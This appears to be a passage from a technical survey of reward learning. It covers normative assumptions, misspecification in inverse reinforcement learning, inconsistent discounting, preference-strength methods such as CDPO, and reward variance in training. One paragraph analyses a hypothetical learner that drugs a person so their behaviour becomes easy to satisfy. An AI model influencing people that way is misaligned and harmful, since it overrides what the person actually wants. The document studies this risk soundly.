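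Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for beliefs about the reward or the planner that observation alone can't supply. Fairly weak ones are enough to make choices informative:

| What the learner assumes | What choices of 62.0%, 37.6% and 0.4% reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| The person chooses better actions more often | a is best, b second and c worst |
| The person follows the Boltzmann formula with some positive β | Also, b's shortfall is a tenth of c's |
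| β is 0.5 | The shortfalls are 1 and 10 |

The second row is enough to exclude the reversed reward. It also excludes the three degenerate pairs for these choices, but many other pairs still fit, including R₁, R₂ and everything between them.

A known difference in reward determines both the size and the sign of β. If everyone agrees that one outcome is worth 10 to the person and another 0, but the person picks the first only 27% of the time, the Boltzmann formula gives a β of −0.1. The learner still has to assume that the same β applies to decisions where the reward is unknown. Skalse and Abate report that in 2019 Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, and met significant practical difficulties.

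Asking people what they want still requires assumptions about how they answer. If someone says "I should be exercising instead of watching television", the remark is itself behaviour, and it is evidence about the reward only if the learner assumes that such remarks are usually sincere and well informed. That may be a good assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

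People infer what others want all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Whether those assumptions must go beyond a preference for simplicity depends on Conjecture 9.

A learner that can influence the person needs a further assumption. Suppose it could drug the person into spending all day on a task that is easy to do perfectly. One explanation compatible with the behaviour is that the drug overrode what the person wanted. Another is that the person always wanted to do this task when drugged. In Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, a learner that gives the second explanation even a small probability may expect to gain by using the drug, if the drugged person's reward is easy enough to satisfy. Ruling out the second explanation requires a judgement about which influences on a person are legitimate.

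### When the assumed rule is wrong

Every practical learner assumes some rule for how people behave, and no simple rule describes people exactly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the assumed rule are harmless. In their setting, the person follows one rule, while the learner assumes another and finds a reward that explains the observed behaviour under that rule. The mildest standard they use requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, whatever the true reward is. A stricter standard requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

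| Assumed rule | When the optimal policies are right | When the ranking of all policies is right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Only if the assumption is exactly true | Not guaranteed, even if the assumption is true |
| Boltzmann choice | If the person takes every action sometimes, and optimal actions most often | If the person follows the Boltzmann formula with any positive β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If the person follows this model at any positive noise level |

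The condition for Boltzmann choice allows large errors. Suppose a person with R₁ chooses a 50% of the time, b 10% and c 40%. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 0.5 calculates shortfalls of 3.2 for b and 0.4 for c, but the true shortfalls are 1 and 10. It still concludes correctly that a is best. But if a is unavailable, it will choose c over b and lose 9.

A learner that assumes optimal behaviour has no such margin. If it sees a Boltzmann chooser take all three actions, it concludes that all three are optimal. However, the standard is strict, because it counts overlooking one of two equally good actions as a mistake, even though doing so is harmless.

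None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount or wrong transition probabilities under either standard, because some changes to the reward cannot be detected under one discount but affect the optimal actions under another. For example, the person who waits for a prize worth 10 has γ = 0.9 and shortfalls of 9 for stopping and 10 for refusing. A learner that assumes γ = 0.89 could reproduce these shortfalls with rewards of 890.1 for waiting, 0 for stopping, −990 for taking the prize and −1,000 for refusing it. Under the true discount of 0.9, those rewards make waiting worth 890.1 − 891 = −0.9, so stopping looks better.

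The mistake does no harm if the agent stays in the same environment and also plans with a discount of 0.89, because it then recovers the same shortfalls it inferred from the person. The harm arises when the agent corrects the discount after learning the reward, or uses the reward in a different environment.

### How large the errors can be

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an almost correct model of how people answer does not guarantee an almost correct reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They remove the effects of shaping and redistribution, rescale both rewards to the same size and compare what is left. R₁ and R₂ are about 0.42 apart on this scale.

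If the learner's discount or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no bound below 0.5 holds for the error in the reward. The example with γ = 0.89 shows how larger rewards and penalties that almost cancel can magnify a tiny error in the discount.

The standard noisy models are also sensitive to small changes in the observed behaviour. With β = 0.5, a person who values two actions at 0.01 and 0 picks the first 50.1% of the time, and a person with the opposite values picks it 49.9% of the time. A slight error in the frequencies can confuse the two, although their rewards are at the maximum distance of 1. Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem arises in any model where small changes to the reward cause only small changes in behaviour.

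These are worst cases, and some of them are implausible. Few people are so nearly indifferent, and a learner biased toward small rewards would not assign −990 to a prize. But requiring every reward function to have a certain overall size doesn't help, because shaping can make the numbers large while the shortfalls stay tiny. Skalse and Abate describe restrictions that can help more, provided the true reward satisfies them. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible, and the general proof about wrong transition probabilities no longer applies. If only a single kind of step has a reward, the proof about wrong discounts no longer applies either.

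The theorems also don't show how often a wrong model causes serious errors in practice, although such errors did occur in the simulations by Chan and colleagues.

### People who discount inconsistently

Even a correct model may leave too much undetermined. In all the models above, people weight a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting, with weights of 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. It can make a person's preferences change as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with the example of a gym.

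Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Going home is worth 0 and ends the task. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. What the person does depends on how they deal with this conflict:

- A *resolute* person keeps to the original plan, and so buys the membership and exercises.
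- A *naïve* person expects to exercise and buys the membership, but then goes home.
- A *sophisticated* person foresees going home and doesn't buy the membership.

A learner that assumed optimal behaviour with ordinary discounting would draw the wrong conclusion from the naïve person's behaviour. The person buys a membership and then goes straight home, so the learner would infer that buying the membership is at least as good as going home at once.

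Suppose instead that the learner knows the discount function and knows that the person is naïve and chooses with Boltzmann noise. Skalse and Abate prove that the choices then determine the reward up to a version of potential shaping adapted to naïve people. They prove a similar result for sophisticated people in tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. In both cases, the learner can therefore recover every shortfall as the person sees it. Skalse and Abate don't have an exact description of what resolute people's choices determine about the reward.

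Those shortfalls may not be enough to decide what the person should do. Suppose a second person gets 1 from buying the membership, −1 from exercising and nothing afterwards. If naïve, this person also values buying at 1 and exercising at −1 when the time comes, so the two people make each choice with the same frequency. If an agent plans for them with ordinary discounting and γ = 0.9, the best plan for the first person is to buy the membership and exercise, which is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9. The best plan for the second person is to buy the membership and go home.

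Skalse and Abate show that the same ambiguity arises in almost any task that ends within a fixed number of steps. For every true reward, some other reward explains the behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies under ordinary discounting. The exception is when γ equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away, which is 0.5 in the gym. Even then, the ambiguity can arise in some longer tasks, because the person's later weights differ from those of ordinary discounting. An agent could avoid it by adopting the person's discounting and naïve planning, but it would then buy the membership and go home, whichever of the two people it was acting for.

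## Which uses of a reward need more than the optimal policy

Whether the missing information matters depends on what the agent will do with the reward. Suppose a person has labelled every action in every state without error, the agent works in the environment the person had in mind, and it can take an optimal action in every state it reaches. Then it doesn't need a reward function. It can take any action labelled "optimal" in its current state without losing any reward, whether the true reward is R₁ or R₂.

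Skalse and colleagues describe this in terms of *ambiguity tolerance*. A use of a reward tolerates the ambiguity in some feedback if every reward that fits the feedback gives the same result. They prove that optimality labels leave open exactly those changes to the reward that don't affect which policies are optimal. Labels are therefore enough for finding an optimal policy, and so is most richer feedback. The main exception is error-free comparison of clips, which may not show whether a gamble is worth taking.

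In practice, nobody labels every state of a large task, environments change, and few agents can act optimally everywhere.

### Agents that can't be right everywhere

The identity that splits a reward into values and advantages shows what an error costs. If we add up the discounted rewards along a course of behaviour, the state values cancel, as they do in potential shaping. What remains is the value of the starting state minus the discounted shortfalls. For any policy π,

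**expected loss of π = E[Σ γᵗ × shortfall(sₜ,aₜ)],**

where the average is over the states and actions that π produces. Shortfalls therefore determine how much every policy loses in an unchanged environment, and ratios between shortfalls are enough to rank all the policies. Labels show only which terms are zero. That is enough to recognise a policy with no loss, but not to compare two policies that both make mistakes.

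Suppose a robot works in two rooms, which it visits equally often. In the first room, action a is worth 10 and b is worth 9. In the second, b is worth 10 and a is worth 1. The labels mark a as optimal in the first room and b in the second. If the robot's camera can't tell the rooms apart, it must take the same action in both. Always taking a loses 4.5 on average and always taking b loses 0.5, but the labels don't show which loss is larger. If the shortfalls of 1 and 9 were swapped, the labels would be the same, but a would be the better choice.

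Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning algorithms often can't guarantee an optimal policy, so it may be prudent to learn a reward that ranks all policies correctly.

The agent also makes errors in states the labels don't cover, because it has to guess there. Knowing how strong a preference is, meaning how much the options differ in value, can improve those guesses. *ResponseRank* gives the example of someone who strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B. If all three lie on one scale, this person must prefer B to C, even if they were never asked to compare the two. In simulations where response times indicated strength, the paper's method matched the performance of a standard method using only 61–83% as many comparisons.

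### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

Developers who train language models on a learned reward usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, partly to preserve its existing abilities. For a single decision, training maximises

**E[R(a)] − λ KL(π‖π_ref),**

where π_ref is the reference policy, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the solution:

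**π(a) = π_ref(a) exp(R(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(a′) exp(R(a′)/λ).**

If we call this policy π̂, we can use its formula to rewrite the objective as λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π̂). The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, so π̂ maximizes the objective.

The sizes of the rewards now affect the policy even when the agent can learn any policy at all. With λ = 2 and a reference policy that mostly takes b, the results for the running example are:

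| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Best penalised policy under R₁ | 17.1% | 82.8% | 0.1% |
| Best penalised policy under R₂ | 91.3% | 8.1% | 0.6% |

Under R₁, replacing action b with action a gains too little reward to justify moving far from the reference policy. A learner that converted the labels into rewards of 10, 0 and 0 would choose action a 94% of the time. If R₁ were the true reward, this policy would earn 9.9 before the penalty, compared with 9.2 for the policy that is best under the penalty. After the penalty, it would score 6.0, compared with 8.9 for the best policy.

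Shortfalls are enough here because adding a constant to all the rewards in a decision doesn't change π. This also holds in longer tasks, provided the environment doesn't change. If the learner knows only the ratios between shortfalls, the designer can adjust λ to compensate for the unknown scale.

### Why recorded winners can't always select the best model

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum apply the problem of unavoidable errors to language models. They prove that no algorithm can always select the model a person prefers overall if its only data is which response the person prefers on each prompt.

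The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model giving the better response to one of them. Two people can agree about which response is better on each prompt but prefer different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Their recorded winners are identical, so any algorithm must return the same model for both people, and that model is wrong for one of them. More comparisons don't help, because the two people agree on every comparison.

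The result depends on which models are available. If training could produce a third model that gives the better response to both prompts, knowing which response wins on each prompt would be enough to select it. Whitfill and Slocum restrict the choice to models that a neural network can represent and that are close enough to the original.

An experiment meant to show that such trade-offs occur tracked 100 held-out comparisons while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Average performance improved, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than at the start. This suggests that trade-offs occur, but imperfect generalisation could also raise some held-out losses, even if the network could fit every comparison.

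### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask for a number as well as a winner: the most that the person would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. If w is that amount for replacing response y with y′ on prompt x, the learner chooses a reward r that minimises the sum of

**(r(x,y′) − r(x,y) − w)².**

They prove that with enough data, the available model with the highest total reward is the one the person prefers. In the two-prompt example, the learner would compare the two amounts.

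The proof assumes that preferences between models satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which imply that a model's value is a sum over prompts. It also assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the person, and that the person would really pay the amounts they state. Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence from experimental economics that real and hypothetical payments often don't differ greatly.

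Combining several people's answers requires another assumption. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation to put them on a common scale. They justify this by noting that multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change which model is best, but that holds only when the constant is the same for every prompt. If one person judges mostly medical questions and another mostly matters of style, scaling their answers separately can make a spelling correction count as much as a medical one.

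Five people gave more than 25,000 judgements, taking roughly 6–10% longer per answer than for a choice alone. On a small set that several people judged, agreement was about 67%.

### Three tests of willingness to pay

The experiments compare DPO with CDPO, a version that fits differences in reward to the stated amounts. Both invert the penalised formula to get a reward from the trained model, since λ log(π/π_ref) recovers the reward up to a constant for each prompt.

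In one experiment, the only choice was how to mix two models that differed on three prompts. People judged the responses to each prompt and then said which model they preferred overall. A method succeeded if it gave more than half the weight to the preferred model. CDPO succeeded in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO succeeded 92% of the time and DPO 33%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when the person had no preference.)

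This is the most direct evidence for the remedy, because it compares each method with people's actual preferences between models. But counting winners was usually enough. Whitfill and Slocum also chose this version of the experiment after promising results in a pilot, so if the 401 cases include the pilot, the results may overstate the true difference.

Another experiment used a reward model to simulate a person and trained a language model with seven billion parameters. DPO was trained only on which response had the higher reward, while CDPO was trained on the exact difference. CDPO improved average reward over the starting model by 50% more than DPO did, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The two methods ranked pairs about equally well when the difference in reward was small, and CDPO's advantage grew with the difference. Real people can't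 supply exact differences, so the experiment indicates how much knowing preference strength could help, rather than how much people's own estimates of it would help.

The remaining experiment repeated the training with the real judgements:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
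| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO ranked no more pairs correctly overall than DPO, but it did better on the important ones and worse on style, as the theory predicts. However, both methods did barely better than chance, and the results depended heavily on the penalty λ. At λ = 0.01, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while at λ = 0.25 both ranked 34% correctly. Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for these figures. The weighted results are consistent with CDPO learning better priorities, but they are much weaker evidence than the experiment with 401 cases.

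### Do choice frequencies measure importance?

The theorem about recorded winners is consistent with the earlier result that Boltzmann choices reveal shortfalls, because the theorem assumes that people answer without error. Asking them again therefore always gives the same winner. If the two people in the proof were Boltzmann choosers, their choice frequencies would differ, and a learner that knew β could tell which prompt mattered more to each of them.

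Whitfill and Slocum doubt that real choice frequencies can be used this way. People might choose the corrected version nearly 100% of the time both when it fixes an obvious spelling mistake and when it fixes dangerous medical advice, although the medical correction matters far more. Even with exact Boltzmann choice, measuring such rare errors would take many comparisons. More importantly, people may almost always choose the corrected spelling because the mistake is easy to see, so the high frequency would reflect low noise rather than a large difference in value.

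The point about sparse data is less decisive, because a learner can combine similar pairs. Most datasets contain only one answer for each pair, which isn't enough to estimate how often people would choose each response in that pair. But if a thousand different pairs each contain one response that cites its sources and one that doesn't, a single answer for each pair can show how often people favour citations. *ResponseRank* also notes that standard methods depend on generalising between comparisons in this way. The accuracy of the estimated strengths then depends on the assumptions about which pairs are similar.

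Whitfill and Slocum also report that the amounts people stated don't follow the logistic distribution that, they say, the Bradley–Terry model (Boltzmann choice between two responses) implies. This is weak evidence against the model, because the model describes how answers vary for a given pair, not how differences in value vary across pairs. They also found that CDPO's error in predicting held-out amounts was 56% smaller than DPO's, but only CDPO is trained to reduce that error.

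Pooling answers from many people creates a separate problem. Halpern and colleagues show that pooled frequencies don't determine the average difference in value unless the response curve is a straight line. Suppose that, with β = 1, 80% of people prefer response y by 1 and the other 20% prefer y′ by 10. Then y wins 58.5% of comparisons, even though people value it 1.2 less than y′ on average. A population in which everyone prefers y by 0.34 would give the same frequency. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, asking each person for two comparisons is enough to tell such populations apart. They also note that many developers reduce several answers to a majority vote before training. This discards the frequencies and keeps only the winners.

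### Why a correct ranking can be a poor training signal

A reward that ranks all responses correctly can still be poor for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies policy gradient methods, which try out responses and raise the probability of those with higher rewards. How quickly these methods learn depends on the *reward variance*, half the average squared difference in reward between two responses drawn from the current policy.

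Suppose a policy chooses actions a and b with equal probability. The reward variance is 0.25 under R₁, where the rewards are 10 and 9, and 20.25 under R₂, where they are 10 and 1. Training on R₁ initially shifts probability towards a one ninth as fast as training on R₂. This does little harm if R₁ is the true reward, because choosing b loses only 1 unit of reward. But if the true reward is R₂ and the learned reward is R₁, training is slow to correct a mistake that loses 9 units, even though R₁ ranks the actions correctly.

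Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. They also prove, for policies that can adjust the probability of each response separately, that a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can take arbitrarily long to improve the true reward, while one that ranks almost every pair incorrectly can improve it quickly. An inaccurate model can work well if it gives one good response a much higher reward than all the others.

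The main experiment used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained a language model on several alternatives, all on the same overall scale. One alternative kept the true ranking but compressed the differences between typical responses, and had a variance of 0.11. Training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on learned reward models with variances of 0.31 to 0.63, even though those models ranked only 59–66% of the language model's own responses correctly. In the first couple of epochs, a learned reward model even worked better than the true reward. Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where training on an inaccurate reward can eventually lower the true reward.

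Exaggerating the differences between rewards can speed up training, so these results don't show that training needs the person's actual shortfalls. A designer who knows only the ranking can choose well-spaced rewards. Binary labels are harder to use this way when the policy rarely takes the best action. If the policy takes action a 0.1% of the time and divides the rest almost equally between b and c, rewards of 10, 0 and 0 for a, b and c have a variance of about 0.1, while R₁ gives a variance of about 20. With R₁, the agent can quickly learn to prefer b to c before it has tried a often enough to learn that a is best.

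Some uses of a reward need only its ranking of responses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this, however small the differences between its rewards.

Training directly on comparisons can also produce larger updates for less important pairs. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example with two pairs. The model assigns a probability of about 50% to the correct winner of a pair with a large difference in reward, and 8% to the correct winner of a pair with a negligible difference. The standard update is proportional to one minus that probability, so the factor is about 0.50 for the pair with the large difference and 0.92 for the pair with the negligible one.

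Other recent methods use the stated strength of a preference to correct this. Some require a larger difference in reward, called a margin, when a person reports a strong preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects that designers have no principled way to decide whether a strong preference should count two or three times as much as a weak one. It treats the levels of strength as ordered categories. Its model predicts the reported level to within one level about 85% of the time, which is a loose standard if there are only a few levels. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the margins but learns a separate scale for each prompt.

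For image generators, *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) compares training on full reward scores with training on only the identity of the best image in each group, which amounts to an optimality label. Training on full scores did better on all five measures at two settings. But full scores also give the order of the remaining images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from knowing the size of the differences between scores.

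### When the environment changes

If the consequences of actions change, knowing every shortfall is no longer enough to identify the optimal actions. In the earlier task with a prize, two rewards with identical shortfalls had different optimal actions once waiting led to the prize only half the time.

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that can depend on the next state. Let τ₁ be the transition probabilities during learning and τ₂ those where the agent will act. By their Theorem 4.2, for any true reward R₁ and any target numbers L(s,a), some reward R₂ differs from R₁ only by redistribution under τ₁ and satisfies

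**E[R₂(s,a,S′)] = L(s,a), with S′ drawn from τ₂(s,a),**

for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. (R₁ and R₂ here stand for any rewards, not those of the running example.)

The proof solves two equations for each such state and action. One keeps the old average reward the same, and the other sets the new average to L(s,a). The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions each sum to one, so they can't be multiples of each other.

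In the earlier example, a walk was equally likely to lead to sun or rain and had an average reward of 5. Suppose the chance of sun rises to 90%. Rewards of −126.25 for sun and 136.25 for rain still average 5 at the old odds, but −100 at the new odds. Feedback that depends only on Q\*, which includes optimality labels, Boltzmann choices and comparisons by regret, can't rule out these rewards, so it guarantees nothing about the average reward at the new odds.

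The theorem applies to arbitrarily small changes, but a small change can move the average a long way only if the rewards are extreme. If the chance of sun rises only to 51%, an average of −100 requires rewards of −5,245 and 5,255. If the learner knows that every reward is between 0 and 10, the same change can move the average by at most 0.1.

If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible and Theorem 4.2 no longer applies. As Skalse and colleagues point out, Q\* then determines the reward completely. Shortfalls still don't determine it, because shaping remains possible. But a reward can also depend on the next state, as it does for a person who enjoys a walk only when the sun comes out.

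Noisy comparisons of clips by partial return do better, because they can determine the reward of each possible step if they include clips of every length. An agent could use those rewards under new transition probabilities as long as the change didn't make new kinds of steps possible.

### Choosing when several rewards still fit

Most reward learning algorithms pick one compatible reward and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the option whose worst loss is smallest:

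**choose x to minimise the maximum of L(r,x) over all compatible rewards r,**

where L(r,x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. The loss depends on the use, so the same set of rewards can be harmless for one purpose and dangerous for another. For an agent that can follow a complete table of labels, the worst loss is zero.

By contrast, the robot that can't tell its two rooms apart needs more than the labels to choose the better action. Suppose it knows only the labels and that no shortfall exceeds 10. Always taking a may lose up to 5 more on average than always taking b, and vice versa. Tossing a coin each time loses at most 2.5 more on average than always taking the better action. Measuring the shortfalls would remove this extra loss.

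Lazzati and Metelli demonstrate the approach with a simulated person called Alice, who likes some objects on a three-lane road more than others. The learner has to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39, but six pieces of feedback are consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. That range includes both positive and negative values, so the feedback doesn't determine which she prefers. The midpoint, 0.2, has the smallest worst-case error, 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary compatible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

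Lazzati and Metelli focus on the worst case because they assume no probabilities over the compatible rewards. A learner with good reason to assign some rewards a higher probability could minimise the average loss instead. If the robot assigned a much higher probability to a large shortfall in the second room than to one in the first, it would always take b.
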